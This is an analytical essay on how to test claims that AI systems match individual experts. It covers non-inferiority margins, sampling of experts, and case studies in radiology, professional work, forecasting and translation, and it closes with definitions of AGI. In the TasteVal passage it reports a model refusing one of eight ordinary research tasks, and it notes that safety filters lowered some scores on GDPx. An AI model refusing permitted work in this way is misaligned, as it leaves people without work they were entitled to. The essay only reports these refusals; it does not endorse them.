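A better approach is to assume that the system is not a match and require the data to rule that out. Let D be the system's mean expected score minus the expert's, and let m be the non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall that testers agree in advance to count as a match. There are three standard tests:

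| Test | What the data must rule out | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| Superiority | D ≤ 0 | The system is better |
| Equivalence | D ≤ −m or D ≥ m | The two are within m of each other |
| Non-inferiority | D ≤ −m | The system is less than m worse, and may be better |

A non-inferiority test comes closest to testing whether a system does "at least as well" as the expert. A system that is far better than the expert fails an equivalence test, much as Feigenbaum's judge could tell an "ultraintelligent" computer from the expert. A system that is exactly as good as the expert passes a superiority test only one time in 20 at the usual 5% level, however many questions it answers.

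A non-inferiority test with a margin of zero is the same as a superiority test, so testers can confirm a tie only if they allow some shortfall. The criterion, S(q) ≥ H(q), allows none, so in practice they can confirm only a slightly weaker version of it.

### A worked case with a five-point margin

Suppose the margin is five percentage points, the pharmacologist gets 80% of her questions right and the system gets 79% of its questions right. If each answers n separately drawn questions, the standard error of the difference is

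SE = √(0.80 × 0.20/n + 0.79 × 0.21/n).

The one-sided 95% upper bound on the shortfall is 0.01 + 1.645 × SE. A bound calculated this way would be at least as large as the true shortfall in about 95% of repeated tests. The system passes if the bound is below 0.05.

With 200 questions each, the standard error is 4.0 points and the bound is 7.6 points, so the system fails. With the same scores on 1,000 questions each, the standard error falls to 1.8 points and the bound to 4.0 points, so the system passes.

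Failing the smaller test does not show that the system is worse than the pharmacologist. If both had a true average of 80%, the system would pass a 200-question test only about 35% of the time. Each would have to answer about 790 questions for the system to have an 80% chance of passing. This rule gives a developer who wants to announce a match a reason to ask more questions.

Giving both sides the same questions can make the test much more efficient. If the pharmacologist alone is right on b questions and the system alone on c, the standard error becomes

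√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Suppose the system and the expert answer the same 200 questions, with b = 11 and c = 9. The scores are still 80% and 79%, but the bound on the system's shortfall falls to 4.7 points, so the system passes. In the earlier example of 100 questions, with b = 9 and c = 15, the system scored six points higher than the expert. The bound on its shortfall is 2.0 points, so it passes a non-inferiority test but not a superiority test.

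### Sampling experts as well as questions

A thousand questions put to one pharmacologist show how the system compares with her. A claim about pharmacologists in general requires a sample of pharmacologists, and the differences between them add to the uncertainty. If k experts answer the same n questions, the variance of the comparison is roughly

v/n + s²/k,

where v is the variance from the choice of questions and s is the standard deviation of skill across the profession. Asking more questions reduces only v/n.

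Suppose s, the spread in the experts' scores, is ten points and the system scores one point below their average. With five experts, the bound on the shortfall stays above eight points even after a million questions. Testers would need about 20 experts to bring it below five. The spread can be wider. In *Cyst-X* (2025), three radiologists read the same 629 pancreas scans and detected 64%, 32% and 42% of the high-risk cysts.

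In radiology, *Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities* compared an AI system with ten radiologists. It used a five-point margin and the Obuchowski–Rockette–Hillis procedure, which treats both the radiologists and the images as samples from larger groups.

### Sixty-eight radiologists and a pancreatic cancer detector

*Artificial intelligence and radiologists in pancreatic cancer detection* (Alves, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI system that looks for pancreatic cancer on CT scans. Sixty-eight radiologists from 12 countries, with a median of nine years' experience, read the scans of 391 patients. The reference answers came from tissue samples and at least three years of follow-up, so they did not depend on the radiologists' opinions.

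The study measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a reader gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen patient with cancer than to one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Alves and co-authors set a non-inferiority margin of 0.05 in advance and planned to test for superiority if the system met it. The system passed both tests, scoring 0.92 to the radiologists' 0.88.

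Hunsaker, Osta and Virostko (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence detection of pancreatic cancer* that the radiologists worked under unusual conditions. The radiologists had no medical histories, laboratory results or earlier scans, and could not consult colleagues. They also knew which disease they were looking for, and 37% of the patients had it, compared with roughly 2% to 7% in the high-risk groups that doctors monitor. Only 6% of the tumours were at the earliest stage, when surgery is most likely to help. The study is strong evidence that the system matches the average radiologist when both have only the scan, but much weaker evidence that it does so for early tumours or in ordinary hospital work.

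A British study used the decisions that experts had made in their normal work. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, compared a Google system with the first person to read each of 115,973 women's mammograms. The margin was again five percentage points. The system detected 54.1% of cancers and the first readers detected 43.7%. Both rates are low because the researchers also counted cancers that were found up to 39 months later.

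The system correctly cleared 94.3% of women without cancer and the first readers cleared 95.2%, so the system raised about nine more false alarms per 1,000 of these women. In a sample this large, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the system was almost certainly slightly worse on this measure. It still passed because the gap was well within the margin.

Among the 2,192 women from the most deprived areas, the system's detection rate was seven points higher than the first readers', but it failed the non-inferiority test. So few of these women had cancer that the 95% confidence interval ran from 10 points worse to 24 points better. Testers need enough cases in each group of patients to show that a system matches experts for that group.

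The choice of margin can also decide the result. *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* reports an AUROC of 0.91 for its system and 0.95 for radiologists. The researchers allowed a 10% shortfall, so the system counted as non-inferior. With a margin of 0.05, it would probably have failed, since the observed gap was 0.04 and the study had only 252 patients.

A fixed margin is also more lenient when experts are very accurate. If the expert is right 80% of the time, a five-point margin lets the AI's error rate reach almost 25%, compared with the expert's 20%. If the expert is right 98% of the time, the AI's error rate can reach almost 7%, more than three times the expert's 2%. The margin should therefore depend on how much harm the extra errors would do, and testers should set it before they see the scores.

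### When experts supply the reference answer

A biopsy can show whether a patient had cancer, but many questions have no such check, so scorers treat an expert's answers as correct. The score then measures agreement with that expert. Suppose two pharmacologists each correctly classify 80% of drug pairs as dangerous or safe, and their errors are independent. They would agree on 68% of pairs, because both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%.

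If two pharmacologists each answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are independent, they will agree on 68% of the questions. A perfect system graded against one pharmacologist's answers would score only 80%. A system that scored 75% would look mediocre, but if its errors were also independent, it would be right about 92% of the time. Researchers therefore need to know how often experts agree with one another before they can interpret a system's agreement with them.

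Testers can also have other experts judge the answers without knowing who wrote them, as in the MYCIN evaluation and OpenAI's GDPval. *A Human-Centric Assessment Framework for AI* proposes also hiding from the judge that an AI is taking part, in case judges who know are biased against it. Each task goes at random to the AI or to a human expert, the judge accepts or rejects the solution, and the testers compare the two acceptance rates. The paper also suggests inserting tasks with known solutions to check that the judge is following the rules.

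Blinding is difficult when the answers are long texts, because a judge may recognise a language model by its layout or favourite phrases. A judge who distrusts AI might then mark the answer down, or one impressed by its polish might overlook a wrong dose. When the judge is a language model, the bias can favour the system. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that automated graders recognise text from models in their own family and score it higher. Testers can reduce the problem by putting all answers in the same format. They can also ask judges afterwards to guess who wrote each answer, to check whether the blinding worked.

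### The alternative annotator test

Researchers increasingly use language models in place of people to label texts and images or grade other models' answers. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a way to decide whether this is justified when there is no answer key. The test needs at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

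Suppose three pharmacologists and a language model each grade the same 100 drug pairs as minor, moderate or major. The test then works as follows:

1. Set one pharmacologist aside. For each drug pair, calculate what share of the other two gave the same grade as she did, and what share gave the same grade as the model.
2. Give the model a point if its share is at least as high as hers, and give her a point if her share is at least as high as the model's. Both get a point for a tie.
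3. Divide each total by the number of pairs. If the model agrees better on 12 pairs, she agrees better on 20 and they tie on 68, the model gets 80% and she gets 88%.
4. Subtract an allowance, ε, from her figure, because human work costs more. The recommended ε is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. Here her 88% becomes 68%.
5. Use a paired t-test to check whether the model's figure is significantly above her reduced one. In this example it is, with a p-value of about 0.018.
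6. Repeat the comparison with each of the other pharmacologists set aside, and correct for the fact that several tests give more chances of a false positive.
7. Calculate the winning rate, the share of people whom the model beats in this sense. The model passes if the rate is at least one half.

The model in this example is eight points behind the pharmacologist but still counts as beating her if the result holds after the correction. The allowance is largest for experts because their time is the most expensive. This makes sense for a researcher with thousands of summaries to grade, but a patient would want a smaller allowance for a pharmacologist than for a crowd worker.

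Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o. At least one model passed on nine of the datasets with some prompting method. Nearly every model passed when ε was above 0.3, and nearly every one failed when it was below 0.05. Results also varied within a dataset. On images of skin lesions, models passed when grading colour but struggled with shape.

The test measures agreement with the group, and the group can be wrong. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed categories, a model that always gives the annotators' majority answer gets the best possible result. A model that correctly disagrees with most of the experts therefore loses points. A model that always gives the same answer can also do well if nearly all the annotators' answers are the same. In one dataset, people gave 89% of summaries the top score for consistency, so a model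 that gave every summary the top score would pass. The proposed remedy is to give more weight to items with rare labels.

The test also has a version for exams with an answer key. Suppose a model scores 70 and three people score 80, 80 and 20. The model beats their mean of 60 but only one of the three people, so its winning rate is at most one third.

The test's variant for "a single expert annotator" uses the expert's labels as the answer key and checks whether the model's labels or a non-expert's are closer to them. Because the model is compared with the non-expert, it can pass without being as good as the expert.

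*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the requirement that the same people label every item, which 11 of its 20 datasets did not meet. Its version repeatedly draws a panel of human answers for each item, replaces one with the model's answer, and measures how much the panel's agreement falls. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. If human agreement is 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, disagreement may rise from 0.4 to 0.44, so agreement with the model on the panel may fall to 0.56. The margin is smaller on tasks where people agree closely.

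Across 18 models, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed the test with the default prompt, and 95 passed with the best prompt for each model. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because there is little shared judgement for a model to preserve.

### The dispute over machine translation

Machine translation shows how a poor choice of judges and questions can produce an apparent match. In 2018, Microsoft announced that its system had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese into English. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the quality scores of human and machine translations. The judges were bilingual crowd workers who rated one sentence at a time.

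Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk repeated the comparison that year with professional translators. When the translators saw isolated sentences, they showed no significant preference between the human and machine translations for accuracy. When they saw whole articles, they preferred the human translations. A system that translates each sentence separately may give a company one name in the headline and another in the third paragraph, and a reader who sees only one of those sentences can't detect the inconsistency.

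*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral et al., 2018) also found that some of the Chinese test articles had been translated from English, and translated text tends to be simpler and easier to translate again. On articles originally written in Chinese, the human translations were better than the machine translations. Professional translators agreed with one another more than non-experts did, and were better at telling human and machine translations apart.

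*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), written by researchers from both groups, concluded that weaknesses in the evaluation had produced the finding of parity. It recommends using professional translators as judges, showing them whole documents, and testing on texts first written in the source language. Translation systems have changed so much since 2018 that the dispute has no bearing on how good they are now.

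A non-inferiority test would not have solved these problems. Judges who cannot tell a good translation from a poor one give both similar scores, so with enough ratings the measured shortfall will be within almost any margin. Testers can check for this by including deliberately flawed translations and seeing whether the judges give them lower scores.

### Weak human baselines

Comparisons can also go wrong when researchers measure human performance badly. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, reviewed 115 human baselines from AI evaluations. Their checklist covers each baseline's design, execution and reporting. They concluded that existing methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to reliably measure differences between people and AI, although developers often claim "super-human" performance.

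McCaslin and colleagues draw on this review in their STREAM standard. They mention small samples, missing measures of uncertainty and human tests that researchers had shortened to save money. They also repeat the advice to work out how many participants a study needs before recruiting them.

SuperGLUE, a once-popular set of ten language tasks, had several of these faults. By 2023 its human baseline ranked eighth on the leaderboard. Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined where the human scores came from. On BoolQ, a task with yes-or-no questions, people scored 89.0% and one of the leading systems scored 92.4%. But people answered only 100 questions, about 3% as many as the systems did, so the human score could easily be three or four points too low by chance.

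That human score also came from a majority vote of five crowd workers, while on another task the researchers averaged individual scores. The overall baseline therefore mixed pooled answers with individual ones. Few if any of the people were experts, and workers on one task earned $3.60 an hour, which may have given them little reason to try hard.

STREAM asks for more than a description of the participants and the conditions they worked under:

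- **The experts.** The report should give their number and disclose anything about recruitment that could bias the sample, such as taking everyone from one laboratory.
- **The scores.** It should give a measure of uncertainty as well as an average, and explain any difference between the human and AI tests, such as letting experts answer only questions in their own field.
- **The grading.** If people graded open-ended answers, it should say whether they knew who wrote them, how many graded each answer, how often they agreed and how they settled disagreements.
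- **A missing baseline.** If there is no human comparison, the developer should explain why and offer another way to interpret the system's score.

McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to say what results would have changed their conclusions, and whether they registered this in advance. Registering the margin in advance would also stop a developer from choosing a ten-point margin after finding a seven-point shortfall.

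STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer can follow it fully and still have a weak test. In one of its invented examples of good practice, 15 experts have a mean score of 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. If a system also scored 62%, the developer couldn't rule out that it was eight points worse than the expert average, so it would fail a test that allows a margin of only five points.

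*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found noticeable gaps. Developers were especially weak at providing sample questions and explaining in detail how they got a model's best performance. When a report also leaves out the number of experts or the spread of their scores, readers cannot calculate a bound on how far the system falls short of experts, so they cannot check a claim that it matches them.

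## How current systems compare with individual experts

Developers publish dozens of test scores with each new model, but most have no expert's score for comparison. In a few fields, experts have done the same work as the models or have judged human and AI work side by side.

### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (October 2026) compares AI models with individual experts on their skill in choosing machine learning experiments. Its eight tasks include selecting text to train a language model on and making a model resist hostile prompts. The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Experts and models each had 40 hours on one graphics processor, over at most five days. The experts could not use AI to plan or interpret experiments.

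Both sides described each experiment in words to a separate AI agent, Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote all the code, ran the experiment and reported the results. The agent had no information about whether it was working for a person or a model.

The main result is a ratio of computing times. For a given score,

multiplier = hours the expert needed / hours the model needed.

The multiplier is 2 if the model takes 20 hours to reach the score the expert had at the end of 40. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, so it would typically match the expert's final score after about 17 hours. This does not mean that its final results were 2.3 times as good. The multiplier counts only the time when the processor was busy, so it excludes the time the model spent thinking between experiments.

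A model that overtakes the expert early gets no extra credit for finishing far ahead. To reduce this problem, the researchers compared the newest models with Claude Opus 5 and then multiplied the result by Opus 5's ratio to the experts, so the figure of 2.3 is partly indirect.

The bar is the best expert attempt at each task. If each expert took one task, each task had three experts on average, which puts the bar at about the 75th percentile of similar experts. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5 was better than this bar on average. But the interval accounts only for the choice of tasks and the variation between the model's runs, and a different group of experts might have set a higher or lower bar.

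The result is much weaker evidence that a model matches the expert on each question. Multipliers often differed between tasks by orders of magnitude, so a model can have a high average and still fall well behind the expert on one task. Opus 5.5 also refused to do one of the eight tasks. The researchers treated this as missing data, and the model's multiplier barely changes when everyone is scored on the other seven. But for someone who needs that task done, a refusal is no better than a failure.

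Everyone used the same coding agent, so differences in programming skill could not affect the result. This is sensible for measuring judgement, but it leaves out a large part of a researcher's job. Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.80 when it did both the planning and the coding and 0.84 when it only planned, so dividing the work doesn't seem to have held the model back. No expert did both, so the test can't show whether a model would beat a researcher who also writes the code.

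The tasks also came with a clear score to improve, which real research often lacks. When the researchers hid the scoring rule on four tasks, Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to establish the size of the drop, and the rule had not been hidden from the experts. But it would be unsurprising if models did worse when they had to decide for themselves what counts as progress.

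The strongest experts were better at one part of the work, telling real improvements from chance variation. They began by measuring how much results varied by chance and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real. Neither the experts nor the models submitted anything with a component new to the research literature.

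Opus 5.5 was also far cheaper, at an average of $282 per attempt compared with $9,123 for an expert, including computing and salary.

### Professional work in 44 occupations

In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts judged finished work instead. The OpenAI team chose 44 mainly digital occupations from the nine largest sectors of the US economy, including health care, finance and manufacturing. They recruited professionals with at least four years of experience, and an average of 14, to write tasks based on their own work and supply the finished product. In one task, an audio technician has to draw a diagram of where a touring band's microphones and speakers go on stage. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average.

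Another expert in the same occupation then ranked the human's work against a model's, with both unlabeled. Each comparison took over an hour. This design fits the matched-specialist reading of the criterion, since the model's work on each task is compared with that of one professional matched to the task.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, which covered 220 of the 1,320 tasks. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-5 was more accurate, but its documents were not as well laid out.

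A score above 50% on this measure would not have shown parity, because ties count in the model's favour. Suppose a model and a professional are equally good and graders call a fifth of the comparisons ties. Each wins 40%, and adding the ties gives the model a score of 60%.

OpenAI has since reported much higher scores on GDPval. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* (March 2026), that model won or tied 83.0% of comparisons, up from 70.9% for GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) gives figures of 84.9% for GPT‑5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI did not say in either announcement who graded the work, but human experts probably did, since Epoch AI describes GDPval as a test that they grade.

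If so, GPT-5.5 was almost certainly better than the professionals on average. The professionals won only 15.1% of comparisons, so the model won more often than they did unless about 70% were ties. But losing a comparison doesn't mean the model is reliably worse at that task. In the original study, two human graders agreed only 71% of the time, so some losses would probably become wins with a different grader.

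The grading was not perfectly blind either. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not change the style, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Margondai and colleagues also point out that many of the strongest claims about AI come from the companies that make it. OpenAI designed GDPval and reported these scores.

A larger limitation of GDPval is that its instructions contain everything the model needs. In an actual job, a professional often has to work out what the client wants, and the models did worse when Patwardhan's team gave them less context. The professional has an advantage too, because they wrote the task from work they knew well. GDPval shows that a model can match a professional on a well-specified assignment, but not that it could replace one for a week.

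### The version with AI judges

GDPval-AA, from Artificial Analysis, uses the same tasks with different graders. In the first version, Gemini 3 Pro chose between two models' work, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. A June 2026 update replaced the single judge with a panel of three models and set the rating of the human professionals' work at about 1,000, according to *GDPval-AA v2*, an unofficial wiki page on systems-analysis.ru.

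The ratings are Elo scores, the system used in chess, in which a lead of 400 points means winning about ten times as often as losing. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) reports the second version in place of GDPval and gives GPT-5.5 a rating of 1,494. The professionals are rated 1,000, which implies that the AI judges would prefer GPT-5.5's work about 94% of the time. Its score on GDPval was much lower, at 84.9%, even with every tie counted as a success. The two sets of scores are clearly not interchangeable, though the models' tools may have differed as well as the judges.

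Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* no longer uses professionals to set its scale. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866, on a scale that assigns a DeepSeek model 1,600. A buyer can use these scores to choose between models, but not to decide whether to choose a model over a professional.

### Doctors

The widest gap between AI and individual doctors is in Microsoft's diagnostic study, where the system scored about twice as high as the best of 21 doctors. The doctors were generalists working without a search engine, so the result does not satisfy the matched-specialist reading. The studies of pancreatic and breast cancer scans come closer because they compared AI with specialists. Both systems at least matched the specialists on average, but neither study shows that the system matched every specialist.

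Newer models score highly on medical tests, but often no doctor's score is available for comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5% on HealthBench Professional, and the results table in OpenAI's announcement compares it only with other models. In the original HealthBench, physicians wrote the marking criteria for 5,000 conversations about health. One physician with a few minutes to reply might miss much of what several physicians would want in an answer. A model could therefore fall well short of full marks and still do better than the doctor a patient would otherwise ask.

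### Forecasters

Forecasting is unusually well suited to comparing AI with individual experts, because both can answer the same questions and be scored against what happens. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest between AI systems, or bots, and ten professional forecasters who work with Metaculus. Four of the professionals beat every bot, but the best bot beat the other six, so it did better than the median professional over the season. Professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

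There were 274 bots, so the one that came first probably owes part of its rank to luck.

Wilson also compared the professionals as a team with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935). This implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the result is compatible with either team being roughly six points better. It doesn't establish a close match, but it does suggest that the gap has narrowed since early 2025, when the professionals won two seasons by about 18 and 20 points. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points, presumably because the weaker bots lowered its score.

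An AI has beaten every human entrant in the Metaculus Cup, a separate seasonal tournament. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported in September that this was the first time an AI had won. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) gives the standings for 20 August, with bots in first, fourth and fifth place and five bots in the top ten. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of the competing bots, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best people.

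Another test, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with the median forecast of superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The superforecasters' median still ranked first that month, according to Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range*. Matching that median is usually harder than matching one superforecaster, because the median pools several people's forecasts.

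But this comparison is less direct than the one at Metaculus, because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024. AI systems now answer different questions, so the scores must be adjusted for difficulty. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* lists this and other objections. Many questions concern weather, sport or financial data, where quick access to data may matter more than judgement. Also, so many systems enter that one could pass the human score by chance.

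Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the concerns are reasonable. The human score also depends heavily on a small share of the questions. *The copier line* explains that the superforecasters' 57 prediction-market questions have the same combined weight as their 521 other questions, so each market question counts about nine times as much as any other question.

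The Metaculus contest is therefore better evidence for the single-expert criterion. It shows that on conventional questions, such as who will win an election, the best AI systems match a typical professional forecaster on average but not the very best ones. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes one remaining challenge as conditional forecasting, such as estimating how a party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Alexander also notes that the leading AI forecasters are specialized systems, and puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind them.

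### Low scores without a human comparison

Scores on some long professional tasks are much lower. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a test in November that covers 11 fields, including chip design, biology, finance and law. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 12%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 9.6%. In finance and law, nearly every model scored exactly zero. Safety filters lowered some models' scores in biology, cybersecurity and AI alignment, so those results partly reflect what developers allow a model to do.

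The leaderboard in SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* ranks 20 models on 206 tasks but includes no people, so it does not show that the models are below an expert. An expert might score 80% or 5% on the same tasks. People often score low on difficult tests. The 12 accountants averaged about 37% on tasks from their own profession, and the average team in the FrontierMath competition solved 19% of the problems.

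A system can also score low because of how designers chose the tasks. Kan and colleagues discuss what it takes to write tasks that leading models solve less than 20% of the time. Suppose an expert and a system can each do 60% of a large pool of tasks, and the expert's success on a task is independent of the system's. If the designers keep only the tasks the system fails, the system scores zero on the test and the expert still scores about 60%. A human baseline on this test would make the system look far worse than an equally capable expert.

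Some comparisons assume a human score. Margondai and colleagues chart human performance at 100% on office tasks at a simulated software company, where the best AI agents completed about 30%. They chose 100% because people routinely do such tasks. They make the same assumption for household chores, of which robots completed 12%. This assumption is reasonable for chores, since most adults can do them, but the accountants' results suggest that it is risky for office work.

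### The Riemann hypothesis and uneven abilities

In mathematics, by contrast, a system has succeeded where experts had failed. In 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think was still being compared with school students. It scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, working on new problems within the contestants' time limit. Margondai and colleagues consider this comparison stronger than most because the organisers certified it.

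In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that they had found while working with Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about a function that governs the distribution of prime numbers, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since then. If q is the question of how to prove it, H(q) was zero for every expert in the world before this proof.

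An AI system can help answer a question that no expert could and still fail the single-expert criterion, because success on one question leaves all the others open. A new proof, for example, does not help someone who wants a forecast of next month's inflation. That person would probably get a better forecast from one of the four best Metaculus professionals than from any of the bots.

The proof is also imperfect evidence about Claude alone, because a mathematician worked with Claude and its own expected score is unknown. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) adds that a separate proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which includes the original hypothesis, appeared on the same day and was produced by people without AI. GPT-6 Astra's solutions to two open Erdős problems are a smaller achievement but clearer evidence of what an AI can do alone, because Astra had no human partner.

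Current systems do better than experts on some questions and worse on others that people find no harder. Different systems also have different strengths. On GDPx, Opus 5.5 was best at chip design, Gemini 4 Carbon at software engineering and GPT-6 Astra at AI research. Someone who can choose a different system for each question will match experts more often than someone who always uses the same one.

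Weaknesses can also disappear quickly. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles that people solved in 62% of recorded attempts, taking a median of 2.2 minutes. When it came out in 2025, leading models scored below 5%. By April 2026, OpenAI had reported 85.0% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.4 completed 75.0% of tasks on OSWorld-Verified, which requires operating a computer through screenshots, compared with 72.4% for people. But on ARC-AGI-3, the next test in the puzzle series, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July.

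### Results by field

| Domain | Expert standard | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning experiments | Best attempt by at least two specialists per task | Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time on average |
| Well-specified professional work | One experienced professional per task | GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of comparisons |
| Month-end accounting | 12 licensed accountants | Opus 5 matched or beat all 12 |
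| Diagnosis of difficult published cases | 21 generalists without a search engine | Microsoft's system beat all 21 |
| Pancreatic cancer on CT scans | Average of 68 radiologists | The AI system was better |
| Breast cancer screening | First reader of each mammogram | The AI system found more cancers, with slightly more false alarms |
| Forecasting at Metaculus | Ten professional forecasters | The best bot beat six and lost to four |
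| Forecasting on ForecastBench | Median forecast of superforecasters in 2024 | Several AI systems showed no significant difference |
| The Riemann hypothesis | Every mathematician who had tried | A mathematician working with Claude posted a proof, and others announced a proof of the generalized version without AI |
| Long professional tasks on GDPx | None | The best model scored 12%, which cannot be compared with an expert |

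## What the bar implies about general intelligence

AI systems have competed with accountants at accounting, radiologists at reading scans and forecasters at forecasting. No person could do well at all three. Whether a machine must do well at all three to count as generally intelligent depends partly on which human the bar refers to.

### One person, or a different specialist each time

Write H(h, q) for the expected score of person h on question q. The one-person reading names the person before the questions:

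there is an expert h such that S(q) ≥ H(h, q) for every q in Q.

The matched-specialist reading starts with the question and then picks the person:

for every q in Q, S(q) ≥ H(e(q), q), where e(q) is a specialist in the field of q.

Invented scores for three people, three fields and two AI systems show how much the order matters:

| | Drug interactions | Kidney surgery | Contract law | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
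| Pharmacologist | 90% | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| Surgeon | 50% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Lawyer | 10% | 20% | 90% | 40% |
| System A | 90% | 45% | 30% | 55% |
| System B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

System A meets the one-person reading because it does at least as well as the pharmacologist in all three fields, but it still gives poor advice about surgery and contracts. System B has by far the highest average in the table, yet it fails both readings because each person beats it in their own field.

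To meet the matched-specialist reading, a system would have to score at least 90% in every field. Each of the three people reaches that score in only one of the three fields. If there were 300 fields, each person might reach it in one or two.

The matched-specialist reading is stricter only because e(q) has to be a specialist in the question's field. If e(q) could be an expert in any field, a system could answer every question about contracts as badly as a surgeon would and still meet the bar.

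A telephone exchange that forwarded each call to the right specialist would meet the bar on this reading. Each caller would get one person's answer rather than a committee's, and nobody on the exchange would have to know everything. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* sets a higher standard for what it calls full AGI, which must perform essentially all human cognitive tasks at the level of top experts or above. It acknowledges that no individual human has this kind of intelligence, though large groups of top experts combined do.

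A tester could also allow some exceptions. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, defines a score that a system must reach on all but a small share δ of its tasks. Applied to experts, the condition becomes

P(S(q) ≥ H(e(q), q)) ≥ 1 − δ,

where q is a random question from the mix that users ask. Suppose δ is 1%, and the system falls short of specialists on 0.8% of questions, all of them about kidney failure. It passes. If a kidney clinic then starts using it and those questions become twice as common, the share rises to 1.6% and the system fails, although nothing about it has changed.

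Majumdar proves a more general result, that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can mean a system no longer counts as AGI. He concludes that a claim of AGI has no definite meaning until someone states the tasks, their frequencies, the scoring rule and the resources allowed. He also objects to "human-level" as a definition, because people differ so much and there is no agreed set of tasks on which to compare them. That objection is fair when the single-expert criterion is stated without details, but it is much weaker once testers have named the experts, the questions and the conditions.

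The criterion avoids a problem that Majumdar finds in more ambitious definitions. No machine could meet a definition that required it to solve every problem, because provably no algorithm can solve some problems, such as deciding whether any given computer program will ever stop. A machine that only has to match an expert can meet the bar even if it fails on the problems the expert fails on.

### What different definitions of AGI ask for

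The term AGI doesn't settle which reading is right, because its definitions compare AI with different groups of people. OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists several other standards. "High-level machine intelligence", as Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom use the term, can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. "Top-human-expert-dominating AI" must match or exceed the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills.

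| Standard | Human comparison | Range of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| *A Definition of AGI* | A well-educated adult | Ten broad cognitive abilities |
| High-level machine intelligence, Müller and Bostrom | A typical human | Most professions |
| High-level machine intelligence, AI Impacts | Human workers, on both quality and cost | Every task |
| OpenAI's charter | Humans in general | Most economically valuable work |
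| Full AGI, Keep the Future Human | Top experts | Essentially all cognitive tasks |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | The best professionals | Virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Single-expert criterion, matched-specialist reading | One specialist in the question's field | Every question |

A typical human cannot perform surgery, so Müller and Bostrom's version makes sense only if "typical human" means a typical member of the profession. That reading is close to the median-specialist bar, but it covers most professions instead of every question.

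One system can be AGI under some definitions and not under others, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues. In 2023, for example, a research team claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. Critics largely agreed about what the model could do but disputed whether it counted as general intelligence.

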